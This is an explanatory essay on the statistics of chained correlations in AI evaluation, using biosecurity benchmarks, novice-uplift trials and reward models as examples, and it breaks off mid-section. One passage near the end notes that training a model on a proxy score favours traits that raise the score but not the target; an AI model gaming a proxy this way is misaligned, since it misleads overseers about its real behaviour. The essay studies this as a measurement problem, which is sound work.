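# What Chained Correlations Can and Cannot Show in AI Evaluation

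## How AI evaluation comes to rest on chains of proxies

AI evaluation tests AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and what is likely to happen when people use them. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that anyone can compare different models on the same tasks. But developers, governments and users mostly want to know about effects outside the test, such as whether a model makes a programmer faster or a dangerous project easier. These effects are slow and expensive to measure, and when the effect would be a catastrophe, waiting to observe it is unacceptable. Evaluators therefore measure a more accessible quantity, called a proxy, in place of the quantity that matters, called the target.

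Evaluators can seldom link a proxy, such as a test score, directly to the real-world effect they care about. They usually rely on a chain of two or more correlations. They argue that the score correlates with some capability and that the capability correlates with the effect, so the score is informative about the effect.

### From a virology test to a novice in a laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test is a good example because developers use it in real decisions. According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped create it, the test has 322 questions on practical virology and emphasises troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Test-takers must pick out every true statement from a list, and human experts average about 22%. In April 2026, SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52%, higher than any expert who had taken it.

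Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic counts any score at or above the expert average as notable. It used this result and other tests to support its assessment that the model may cross a risk threshold, defined as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological weapons.

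Three quantities matter here: the model's score on the questions, its ability to help someone troubleshoot real laboratory work, and the chance that a novice using the model succeeds at that work. Only the score is easy to obtain, and evaluators can collect it for every new model. The link from score to troubleshooting ability rests mostly on a reasonable argument about the questions' design, not on a measured correlation. Experts wrote the questions to draw on practical knowledge, so a model that answers them well should also be good at troubleshooting.

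Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from people, further along the chain, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices access to several models and had them work through eight sets of biology problems, including the virology test. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Oddly, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. Zhang and colleagues call the ordinary test score, from a model answering alone in a single attempt, "a helpful proxy measurement" that could overstate or understate the real effect on users. Their own study tests people using models, but those people are still answering questions at a desk.

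The chain ends in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices. The core workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, too few in either group to settle much. They write that benchmarks of this kind are "often interpreted as predictors of utility for novices".

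Neither study supplies the missing correlation, because participants in both could switch freely among several models, so each study estimates the effect of having models at all. To learn whether higher-scoring models help novices more, researchers would have to run a comparable trial for each of many models and compare the results with the models' scores. That is unlikely to happen soon because of the expense. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a well-powered trial with people costs millions. Researchers might repeat such a trial every year, but not for every release. SecureBio builds such tests itself, but the essay concedes that the connection between test performance and potential for harm is "poorly understood". It proposes finding "correlates of uplift", where uplift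 means how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers would then use a few expensive trials to interpret many cheap scores.

Anthropic does not base its decisions on this chain alone. In June 2026, writing about the earlier Claude Mythos 5, it called its automated biology tests "one indicator among several" and noted that real-world capability tends to lag behind performance on well-specified tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier examined several developers' tests. Its *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests make the danger plausible but do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its precautions without such evidence.

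### How common the pattern is

Safety evaluations in general seem to rely on chains of proxies, not only those in virology, where the target is so dangerous to observe. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a survey of the field, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks by hand and diagnosed a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Benchmark designers turn an abstract idea such as safety into a set of prompts or scenarios, then reduce the model's outputs to a number. A safety score is therefore already two steps removed from safety before anyone connects it with events outside the test.

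Two of the survey's counts give an idea of how much drops out along the way. In 79% of the benchmarks (166 of them) the main or only measure is a pass/fail rate, under which a trivial lapse and a grave one weigh the same. And 68% (143) rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, meaning one prompt and one answer. People don't use models like that when the work is hard; the novices in the laboratory trial averaged 23 prompts a day. Yu and colleagues also found that only 38% of the benchmarks tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Their example of the resulting trouble is a toxicity score that falls by half. Users' exposure to harm need not fall by half, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to anything users experience. (They propose combining failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant requests occur in real use.)

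Yu and colleagues describe these counts as indicative trends, since they come from manual coding. The counts also describe only how tests are designed, so they can't rule out that a crude single-turn test ranks models correctly by how dangerous they are. They do show that researchers usually don't check the inference from a test score to harm.

### What a correlation is

The usual measure of how closely two sets of scores go together is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is what "correlation" means from here on. Suppose five models answer a question set, and experts then rate, from 0 to 10, how well each model helps with troubleshooting. The figures are invented.

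| Model | Score on the question set (%) | Troubleshooting rating |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 3 |
| Q | 30 | 2 |
| R | 40 | 5 |
| S | 50 | 4 |
| T | 60 | 6 |

The average score is 40 and the average rating is 4. For each model, we multiply its distance from the average score by its distance from the average rating. Model P is 20 below on score and 1 below on rating, which gives (−20) × (−1) = 20. The other four products are 20, 0, 0 and 40, so the total is 80. A positive total means that models above average in one column tend to be above average in the other.

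The total also depends on the units, so the last step is to divide by the largest total that columns with this much spread could have produced. To get that figure, square the distances in each column and add them up (1,000 for the scores, 10 for the ratings), multiply the two sums and take the square root, which comes to 100. The correlation is 80/100 = 0.8. In symbols, with x and y for the two columns and x̄ and ȳ for their averages:

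r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 means a falling one. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relation, though there may be a curved one. Some researchers report a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and ignores the gaps between their scores.

A correlation can be high even when the effect is tiny. If all five ratings fell between 4.0 and 4.1 but kept their relative positions, the correlation would still be 0.8, though the best model would be barely more useful than the worst. The toxicity example has much the same limitation. Even if a score tracked harm closely, we wouldn't know from that how much harm goes with a given drop in the score.

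### Models, answers and product changes

Each of the five rows in that table represents a model. The unit of analysis is whatever each row represents, and a different unit would give a different correlation between the same two quantities.

In another invented case, the proxy is how much technical detail an answer contains, and the target is how much the answer helps a novice. Both are scored from 1 to 9. Three models give three answers each.

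| Model | First answer (detail, help) | Second answer | Third answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| V | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| W | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |

Across the models' averages, the correlation between detail and help is 1, because stronger models give more of both. Within any one model's answers, it is −1, because among answers of the same general quality, the more detailed ones are harder to follow. Across all nine answers, it is 0.8. All three figures are correct, but quoting one means very little without stating whether it compares model averages, one model's answers, or all the answers together.

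Suppose the developer of model V changes its instructions so that every answer carries more detail. The table can't show whether novices would then get more help, because it describes answers from before the change. The change might bring out knowledge the model had been leaving unsaid, or it might only make the answers longer. Measuring a correlation across product changes would require a table in which each row is a change, with one column for the resulting shift in detail and another for the resulting shift in help. This third correlation could differ from the other two in both size and sign.

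Correlations can also be computed across users. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who used the models more heavily were more likely to succeed at growing cells, and found no clear relation. This finding is relevant to how people use models, but has little bearing on whether a better-scoring model would have helped them more.

### Human judgement, reward models and trained behaviour

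Developers use similar chains to train AI systems. They want a model to give answers that people find good, but people can't read the millions of answers that training produces. So developers collect a smaller number of human judgements, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and train a separate model to predict them. This reward model gives each answer a score meant to match a person's judgement as closely as possible. Developers then use the scores to train another model, or to select the highest-scoring of several answers it has written.

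Here the target is the quality of the trained model's behaviour, as people would judge it, and the proxy is the reward model's score. Developers can easily check how often a reward model agrees with people on pairs of answers it has not seen before, and it is natural to expect that a reward model with better agreement will produce a better-behaved model. That expectation changes the unit of analysis from answers to whole reward models, compared by the behaviour they produce. Training also changes the answers, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text on which it was checked.

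One chain runs from test score through capability to risk or helpfulness in the world, and the other runs from human judgement through reward model to trained behaviour. In both, people most want to connect the quantities at the two ends, but those are the quantities least often measured together. If the invented table of five models also had a column for novice success, anybody could calculate its correlation with the question score, and no chain would be needed. Chains arise because one group of researchers measures the first link on one set of cases, another group measures the next link on a different set, and no one measures both ends on the same cases.

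Suppose that, across models, question scores correlate with troubleshooting ability at 0.8, and troubleshooting ability correlates with novice success at 0.8. These two correlations limit the correlation between question scores and novice success to a range, which can be calculated with an exact formula. They don't imply that it is about 0.8, or that it is 0.64, the product of the two. Where it falls within the range depends on facts about models and people that the two correlations don't contain.

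## What two correlations imply about a third

If both links are correlations of 0.8, the correlation between question scores and novice success can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. If both are 0.5, it can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so novices could even tend to succeed less often with higher-scoring models.

To state the general rule, let X be the question score, Y troubleshooting ability and Z novice success. Let a be the correlation between X and Y, b the correlation between Y and Z, and c the unknown correlation between X and Z. Then:

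ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] ≤ c ≤ ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Given a and b, c can take any value between these limits and none outside them. This rule assumes that a and b are exact and describe the same models. In practice, correlations have sampling error and often come from different sets of models, so c is even less constrained.

### Splitting off what the middle quantity explains

The proof uses only school algebra. First, we rescale each of the three columns by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Each column then has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Rescaling doesn't change the correlations, and the correlation between two columns is now the average of their row-by-row products.

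Next, split X into a part that follows Y in a straight line and a remainder. The part that follows Y is aY, so the remainder is E = X − aY. It has two useful properties:

- E is uncorrelated with Y. The average of E × Y is the average of XY minus a times the average of Y², which is a − a = 0.
- The average square of E is 1 − 2a² + a² = 1 − a².

Split Z in the same way, into bY and a remainder F = Z − bY, whose average square is 1 − b². Now multiply X by Z:

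XZ = (aY + E)(bY + F) = abY² + aYF + bYE + EF

Take the average of each term. The average of Y² is 1, and the two middle terms average to 0 because the remainders are uncorrelated with Y. That leaves c = ab + the average of EF. If p is the correlation between the two remainders, the average of EF is p times their two standard deviations, and so:

c = ab + p√[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here p is the partial correlation between X and Z, which is the correlation that remains after removing their linear relation to Y. Like any correlation, it lies between −1 and 1. (For two columns u and v on the common scale with correlation r, the average of (u − v)² is 2 − 2r and the average of (u + v)² is 2 + 2r. Averages of squares can't be negative, so r must lie between −1 and 1.) Setting p to −1 and then to 1 gives the two limits on c. If a or b is exactly 1 or −1, one remainder is zero and c equals ab.

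Real data could reach these limits. If W is any quantity that is uncorrelated with Y and on the same scale, then X = aY + √(1 − a²)W and Z = bY − √(1 − b²)W have correlations a and b with Y. Their remainders are opposites, so c is at the lower limit. With links of 0.8, X is 0.8Y + 0.6W and Z is 0.8Y − 0.6W, so c = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Here W could be any trait that raises a model's score on the questions and makes its advice harder for a novice to follow. Changing the minus sign in Z to a plus gives the upper limit, and mixing in another uncorrelated quantity gives every value in between.

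### The same limits from a matrix and from angles

Statisticians often get the range from the correlation matrix, the square table that lists every pairwise correlation:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | a | c |
| Y | a | 1 | b |
| Z | c | b | 1 |

Any weighted sum of X, Y and Z has a variance (the square of the standard deviation), and a variance is never negative. Matrices with this property are called positive semidefinite, and their determinants are never negative either. For this matrix that means:

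1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

Completing the square in c turns this into (c − ab)² ≤ (1 − a²)(1 − b²), which gives the same range. For three quantities the condition is also sufficient, so if each correlation lies between −1 and 1 and the determinant isn't negative, some set of data has exactly those correlations.

The geometric version is the easiest to remember. A column of scores for five models is a list of five numbers, so we can treat it as an arrow in five-dimensional space. Once we subtract each column's average from its scores, the correlation between two columns is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 is an angle of 0°, a correlation of 0 is a right angle, and −1 means that the arrows point in opposite directions. Even a correlation of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°, while 0.8 is about 37° and 0.5 is 60°.

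If Y is 37° from X and Z is 37° from Y, then Z is at most 74° from X, so the correlation between X and Z is at least 0.28, the cosine of 74°. It can be as high as 1, if Z coincides with X. *Complexity of the positive semidefinite matrix completion problem with a rank constraint* (E.-Nagy, Laurent and Varvitsiotis, 2012) states the condition for three quantities in terms of angles. No angle may exceed the sum of the other two, and all three together may not exceed 360°.

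Arcs on a sphere from Y to X and from Y to Z form two sides of a triangle. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) applies the spherical law of cosines to this triangle, which gives the cosine of the third side as the product of the other two cosines plus a correction. The correction depends on the angle between the arcs at Y, whose cosine is the partial correlation p. When both arcs are short, the correction is small, so if X and Z are both very strongly correlated with Y, their correlation with each other must be close to the product of those two correlations.

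### When the sign is certain

Often an evaluator would settle for knowing that c is positive, so that higher scores at least go with more success. When a and b are both positive, the lower limit is above zero exactly when ab is greater than √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]. Squaring both sides and cancelling a²b² leaves a simple condition:

a² + b² > 1

The square of a correlation is the share of one quantity's variation that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. If X and Z were uncorrelated, the shares of Y's variation that they account for wouldn't overlap, so their total couldn't exceed 100%. If the two shares add up to more than 100%, then X and Z must be correlated. *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* applies this test to a standard data set on cars, where the squares add up to 1.26, so the sign of the third correlation is certain.

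For two equal links, the threshold is √0.5, or about 0.71.

| Both links | Lowest possible end-to-end correlation | Highest | Product of the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 1 | 0.09 |

Two variables can each correlate with a third at about 0.71 and still be uncorrelated with each other. For example, suppose Y is the sum of two uncorrelated variables, X and Z, with equal variance. Each accounts for half the variance in Y, so each correlates with Y at about 0.71. If X and Z are uncorrelated and each correlates with Y at only 0.3, each accounts for 9% of the variance in Y, which leaves 82% for everything else.

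Four hypothetical models illustrate how a reversal could happen. Experts rate each model's troubleshooting, giving credit for both knowledge and clear explanations. The question set tests only knowledge, and novices benefit only from clarity.

| Model | Question score (%) | Troubleshooting rating | Novices who succeed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| K | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| L | 30 | 4 | 1 |
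| M | 40 | 6 | 2 |

The rating correlates at 0.45 with both the question score and novice success, but the question score and novice success correlate with each other at −0.6. This is the lowest value the first two correlations allow, because the rating here is exactly the sum of novice success and one-tenth of the question score. An evaluator who saw only the first two correlations could not tell that the third was negative.

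When the two links are unequal, the upper limit also falls below 1. Links of 0.9 and 0.5 give a range from 0.07 to 0.83. If one link is only 0.3, the other has to exceed 0.95 before the sign of the end-to-end correlation is certain. In *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, Safer and Watson (2008) looked for link strengths that guarantee a chosen level of correlation, to connect variables from different studies. By the formula above, two equal links must reach 0.87 to guarantee an end-to-end correlation of at least 0.5, and 0.95 to guarantee at least 0.8.

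These results were already in the eighth edition of *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* (Yule, 1927), which derives the range by requiring that the partial correlation lie between −1 and 1. Yule warned that the two known correlations must be "very high if even the sign of the third can be inferred", and gave 0.707 as the threshold when they are equal. The book also notes that if both are zero, the third can take any value from −1 to 1.

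In 1956 the psychologist R. L. McCornack used the formula from a later version of the book, by Yule and Maurice Kendall, to criticise studies that compared ways of weighting test items. JLLJ, who publishes statistical notes under those initials, recomputed some of McCornack's values. If two ways of scoring a test correlate at 0.98, and one correlates at 0.3 with an outcome, the other's correlation with that outcome could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.48. If the two scorings correlate at only 0.94, it could even be negative. Similarly, a shortened or rewritten version of an AI benchmark may agree closely with the original but correlate quite differently with a weakly related outcome.

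According to Freakonometrics' *Non transitivity of correlation for random vectors in dimension 3* (2012), Kendall set the determinant condition as an exercise in 1948, and Langford, Schwertman and Owens published it as a theorem in 2001. They were asking whether positive correlation is transitive, meaning that if X is positively correlated with Y, and Y with Z, then X must be positively correlated with Z. Paulos (2010), in *Who's Counting*, retold their example from baseball. Players who make many base hits tend to hit more triples and also more home runs, but players who hit many triples don't tend to hit many home runs.

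### Longer chains

In a longer chain, the worst case is that each link turns the arrow further in the same direction, so the angles add up. With n equal links, the correlation between the first and last variables is certain to be positive only if each link's correlation exceeds cos(90°/n), which keeps the total angle below 90°.

| Number of links | Each link must exceed | Lowest end-to-end value with links of 0.9 | Product of links of 0.9 |
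|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.92 | −0.23 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.63 | 0.59 |

Four links of 0.9 would be impressive in almost any field, but they don't guarantee that the first and last variables in the chain are positively correlated. The virology example has three links if novices' performance on biology problems at a desk stands between a model's troubleshooting ability and the novices' success in a laboratory. If those links were equally strong, each would have to exceed about 0.87 to guarantee a positive correlation between the two ends.

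With weaker links a chain can reverse completely. *correlation chains*, a blog post prompted by a comic strip, has a neat example in which each quantity has just three values:

| Quantity | Values |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, −3 |
| Second | 3, −1, −2 |
| Third | 2, −3, 1 |
| Fourth | −1, −2, 3 |

Each quantity correlates with the next at exactly 0.5, but the fourth is the first with its signs flipped, so those two correlate at −1. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and three such angles can add up to 180°. For a chain of n links, the post gives a threshold of cos(180°/n), which is about 0.8 for five links. Correlations above that threshold rule out a complete reversal between the first and last quantities, but all five must exceed 0.95 to rule out any negative correlation.

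In a long chain, the unmeasured correlations among the quantities don't restrict the correlation between the ends any further than adding angles does. Barrett, Johnson and Tarazaga proved in 1993 which values a closed loop of correlations can take, and *Complete Facial Reduction in One Step for Spectrahedra* (2017) restates their result for a chain of equal links. Laurent, Mascarin and Telen (2026), in *The Algebraic Boundary of Graph Elliptopes*, give the general version, which sets inequalities on the angles around a loop. For a single loop, these inequalities are necessary and sufficient, so whenever the angles satisfy them, the unmeasured correlations can be given consistent values.

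For a chain of positive links, these inequalities give the range of possible end-to-end angles. The largest possible angle is the sum of the link angles, or 180° if the sum is larger. The smallest is the largest link angle minus all the others, or 0° if that is negative. For example, links of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 have angles of about 18°, 26° and 53°. These sum to 97°, so the end-to-end correlation could be as low as −0.12. The smallest possible angle is 53° − 26° − 18° = 9°, so the correlation could also be as high as 0.99.

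When the two ends of a chain are impractical to measure together, measuring a correlation that skips one step can substantially raise the lowest possible end-to-end correlation. Suppose that in the chain of four links of 0.9, researchers also measure the correlation between the first and third quantities and find 0.81. That is an angle of 36°, whereas the two links alone allow up to 52°. The largest possible angle between the ends falls from 103° to 88°, and the lowest possible end-to-end correlation rises from −0.23 to 0.04. If the third and fifth quantities also correlate at 0.81, it rises to 0.31.

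### When multiplying the links is right

People who chain correlations more carefully often multiply them, so that two links of 0.8 become 0.64. By the formula c = ab + p√[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)], if neither link is perfect, the product is right if and only if the partial correlation p is zero. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) uses this equivalence to restate a researcher's assumption about an unmeasured quantity as a limit on a partial correlation.

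One argument for the product applies when we know only the two links. We can then treat the remainders E and F as arrows pointing in random directions, with every direction at right angles to Y equally likely. Because F and −F are equally likely, positive and negative values of p cancel out on average, and the expected value of c is exactly ab. Even weak positive links therefore make a positive end-to-end correlation more likely than not, but its expected value is much smaller than either link. Two links of 0.3, respectable in much of social science, give an expected correlation of 0.09.

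Another argument assumes that X and Z are conditionally independent given Y, meaning that once we know a model's troubleshooting ability, we learn nothing more about novice success from its question score. We can then find the average of XZ by multiplying the average X by the average Z at each level of Y, then averaging these products over the levels. If the average of Z rises with Y in a straight line, it equals bY on the common scale, so the average of XZ is b times the average of XY, which is ab. The argument also works if the average of X, instead of Z, is a straight line in Y.

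Without the straight line, conditional independence is not enough to infer even the sign of the third correlation. *Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) shows this with examples, one of which can be adapted to AI evaluation. Suppose that troubleshooting ability has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, and models come in two types. Steady models are always at level 1. Erratic models are at level 0 in 60% of cases and level 2 in the other 40%. A novice succeeds 10% of the time with a model at level 0 or 1, and 90% of the time with a model at level 2, whatever its type.

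Steady models have a higher average ability than erratic ones (1.0 against 0.8), but novices succeed 10% of the time with steady models and 42% of the time with erratic ones. With equal numbers of each type, being steady correlates with ability at 0.14, and ability correlates with success at 0.57. The product of these correlations is 0.08, but the actual correlation between being steady and success is −0.36. This happens even though type affects success only through ability, so conditional independence holds. Success depends on reaching level 2, which steady models do less often despite their higher average. Such thresholds are plausible in laboratory work, where a nearly correct protocol may produce nothing.

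Jiang and colleagues also found conditions under which the sign does carry over to the third correlation. Under conditional independence, it carries over if a higher X never makes Y less likely to exceed any given level, and the average of Z never falls as Y rises. Steady models fail the first requirement because their chance of exceeding level 1 is zero. Evaluators could check both requirements using separate studies of the two links, if those studies report full distributions and not only correlations.

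They tested a related result on data from an experiment in which 1,801 unemployed workers received either job-search workshops or a booklet of tips. They split the data in half and pretended that one half recorded only workshop assignment and confidence in the job search, and the other only confidence and symptoms of depression. The workshops were associated with more confidence, and confidence with fewer symptoms, so they inferred that the workshops were not associated with more symptoms. In the full data, the workshop group did have fewer symptoms, although the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The inference also required assuming that the workshops did not worsen symptoms among people with the same level of confidence. They could support that assumption only from the full data, which someone with two separate studies wouldn't have.

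Conditional independence alone does limit how strong the correlation between the ends can be. The *maximal correlation* of two quantities is the highest correlation they can reach when any function may be applied to each. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) proves that, under conditional independence, the maximal correlation between the ends is no greater than the product of the maximal correlations of the links. The product of the ordinary correlations is not an upper limit, though, because an ordinary correlation can be far below the maximal one. In the example with steady and erratic models, a model's ability determines its type, so the maximal correlation of that link is 1, while the ordinary correlation is 0.14.

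### What an assumption about the remainder buys

The guaranteed range is wide because it covers every value of the partial correlation p from −1 to 1. An evaluator who can justify a narrower interval for p gets a narrower range for c. With two links of 0.7, the formula becomes c = 0.49 + 0.51p. If p is within 0.3 of zero, c is between 0.34 and 0.64, compared with −0.02 to 1 when p is unrestricted.

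| Both links | Range if p is within 0.3 of zero | c is negative if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.75 to 0.87 | (cannot be negative) |
| 0.8 | 0.53 to 0.75 | (cannot be negative) |
| 0.7 | 0.34 to 0.64 | −0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 to 0.48 | −0.33 |
| 0.3 | −0.18 to 0.36 | −0.10 |

The last column is perhaps the most useful. Two links of 0.7 don't guarantee a positive third correlation, but it can be negative only if the remainders have a nearly perfect negative correlation. With two links of 0.3, a slight negative correlation between the remainders is enough. Rejecting both chains because "correlation isn't transitive" ignores this large difference.

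The two links contain no information about p, so any assumption about it has to come from cases in which someone measured all three quantities, or from an understanding of why they are correlated. If X affects Z only through Y, or if Y is the common cause of both, p should be near zero as long as the relations are roughly linear. If another trait raises both X and Z, p tends to be positive. General fluency might do this by helping a model answer the questions and making it easier for novices to work with. If Y is a result of X and Z together, as the experts' rating was a sum of knowledge and clarity, p tends to be negative and can be strongly negative.

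When all three correlations are known, the formula can also be solved for the partial correlation between X and Z, controlling for Y. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, Y and Z at 0.5, and X and Z at 0.4, the partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2. X and Z then have something in common beyond what they share with Y, and an evaluator might reasonably use that partial correlation in similar cases.

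### Whether the worst cases matter

One could object that all these reversals are contrived, because reaching the lower limit requires the remainders to be exact opposites, and unrelated things hardly ever line up like that. By the random-direction argument, the standard deviation of p for N models is 1/√(N − 2), or about 0.24 for 20 models. Two links of 0.5 would then produce a negative end-to-end correlation only about 8% of the time. In *correlation chains*, a simulated chain of links of 0.5 first reached a negatively correlated quantity at the sixth step, whereas the worst case is a complete reversal at the third.

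The objection is reasonable when nobody had a reason to pick one proxy over another. It is weaker for small comparisons. With five models, every value of p is equally likely under the same assumption, and two correlations of 0.5 give a negative third correlation one time in three. For large samples, the assumption becomes hard to believe. Across a thousand answers, p would have a standard deviation of 0.03, so treating the directions as random amounts to assuming that the partial correlation is practically zero. Real traits of models and answers overlap and trade off systematically, and collecting more answers doesn't change that.

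The objection is also weak because people choose proxies. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2021), in *Cheating with Models*, asked how large a false correlation an analyst can produce by fitting the wrong causal diagram to Gaussian data. As a basic check, the fitted diagram must still reproduce each variable's individual distribution. They found that as the number of variables grows, the estimated correlation can get as close to 1 as the analyst likes, whatever the true correlation is.

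A chain of strong correlations can connect two uncorrelated quantities. Suppose eleven quantities are arranged so that each is 9° from the next and the two ends are 90° apart. Each of the ten links is then a correlation of 0.988, but the ends are uncorrelated. Multiplying the links gives 0.88. This is wrong because it assumes that the partial correlations are zero, when each 9° turn continues in the same direction as the one before.

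*Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, shows that the construction is less misleading with yes/no variables. If each of the eleven quantities records only whether the original was above or below average, the correlation between neighbors falls to 0.9 and the product of these correlations falls to 0.35. The first and last quantities are still uncorrelated. Adding more links can't push the product of such a chain above about 0.37, so pass/fail measures limit how far this particular construction can mislead.

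A benchmark designer who tries several intermediate measures and keeps the one most strongly correlated with X and Z may unintentionally choose a Y that blends the two, which makes p negative. Developers go further when they train a model to raise its score on a proxy, because training favours any trait that raises the score, including traits that don't improve the target or that make it worse.

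## Why measured correlations say less than the formula assumes

The formula requires exact correlations, but evaluators have only estimates, based on noisy scores for a set of models chosen for convenience, often 20 or fewer. The small sample, the noise and the choice of models can each shift an estimated correlation enough to change whether the chain guarantees a positive correlation.

### Twenty models are not many

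Suppose a study of 20 models finds a correlation of 0.8. Another 20 models from the same population would give a different figure. To work out how different, statisticians use the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1 so that the errors follow a roughly normal curve:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With n = 20 models, the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.24. The 95% interval for z extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.62 to 1.57, which corresponds to correlations from 0.55 to 0.92.

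If both true links are at the lower ends of their intervals, the end-to-end correlation could be as low as −0.39, compared with a minimum of 0.28 if both links are exactly 0.8. This is pessimistic, because two independent estimates would both be that far off less than once in a thousand times. Still, a 95% interval for the lowest possible end-to-end correlation, allowing for errors in both links, reaches down to about −0.2. Each study would need about 85 models to keep its link's interval above the 0.71 threshold.

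Most comparisons include too few models to measure a correlation precisely. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) used 15 models and reports a standard error of 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero, which is small enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none. Epoch AI publishes correlations between pairs of benchmarks that may have only five models in common. The median rank correlation is 0.73, and a Pearson correlation of 0.73 from five models would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.43 to 0.98. The median across many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair, but a chain uses the correlations for particular pairs.

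Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recomputed the agreement between benchmarks on different subsets of models to measure how unstable it is. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For two well-known chatbot benchmarks, tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models included. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more.

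The number of models also overstates the evidence, because models from one family share training data and methods and tend to get similar scores. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models from 31 families and calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole families rather than single models. With 53 independent models, a correlation of 0.8 has an interval from 0.68 to 0.88. If the models in each family were interchangeable, the effective sample size would be 31, and the interval would widen to between 0.62 and 0.90.

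### Noise in the scores

A model's score depends partly on which questions the test happens to include, on chance in the model's answers and on the grader's mistakes. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in two scores are independent, Spearman's attenuation formula gives the effect on their correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

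If the true correlation is 0.75 and both measures have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.6. Noisier measures can shrink it much more. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated 200 people taking two psychological tests, with noise set to match real experiments, and a true correlation of 0.78 shrank to 0.33. A benchmark with thousands of questions should be less noisy than those tests, but the last measure in a chain may not be. For example, success rates would be very noisy if only ten novices tried each model.

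The range still holds for noisy scores, but noise makes it wider. Two observed links of 0.6 allow an end-to-end correlation as low as −0.28. Correcting each link for noise, by dividing it by √(0.8 × 0.8), raises it to 0.75 and the lowest possible end-to-end correlation to 0.13. The corrected range describes the underlying quantities, so an evaluator who makes decisions from the noisy score still has to accept the weaker correlation.

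The correction also magnifies the sampling error, since it divides the error by the same number as the correlation. The reliabilities are themselves estimates, which adds more uncertainty. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives a standard error that includes both. For an observed correlation of 0.6 from 50 models, with reliabilities of 0.8 that each have a standard error of 0.08, the correction raises the estimate to 0.75 but widens the 95% interval from roughly 0.42–0.78 to 0.50–1.00.

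When reliabilities are low, Spearman's correction can produce impossible correlations. Rouder and colleagues applied it to simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and got values from 0.38 to 1.72, with about 10% of them above 1.

Errors can also push a correlation up. If the same grader favours long answers on two tests, long-winded models gain on both, and the tests correlate for a reason unrelated to ability. Spearman's correction would then raise a figure that is already too high. This is a realistic worry for AI benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found cases in which tests that shared a design feature, such as the scoring format, correlated more strongly than tests of the same concept.

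### Only the best models

Evaluators usually care most about the newest and strongest models, whose scores lie close together. Looking at only part of the range of scores can change the correlation, an effect called range restriction. Suppose troubleshooting ability follows a straight line when plotted against score, with the same scatter everywhere. If we keep only the high-scoring models, the line and the scatter stay the same but the scores vary less, so the line accounts for a smaller share of the differences in ability and the correlation is weaker.

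The standard correction, due to the psychologist Robert Thorndike, recovers the correlation across all models from the one in the restricted group:

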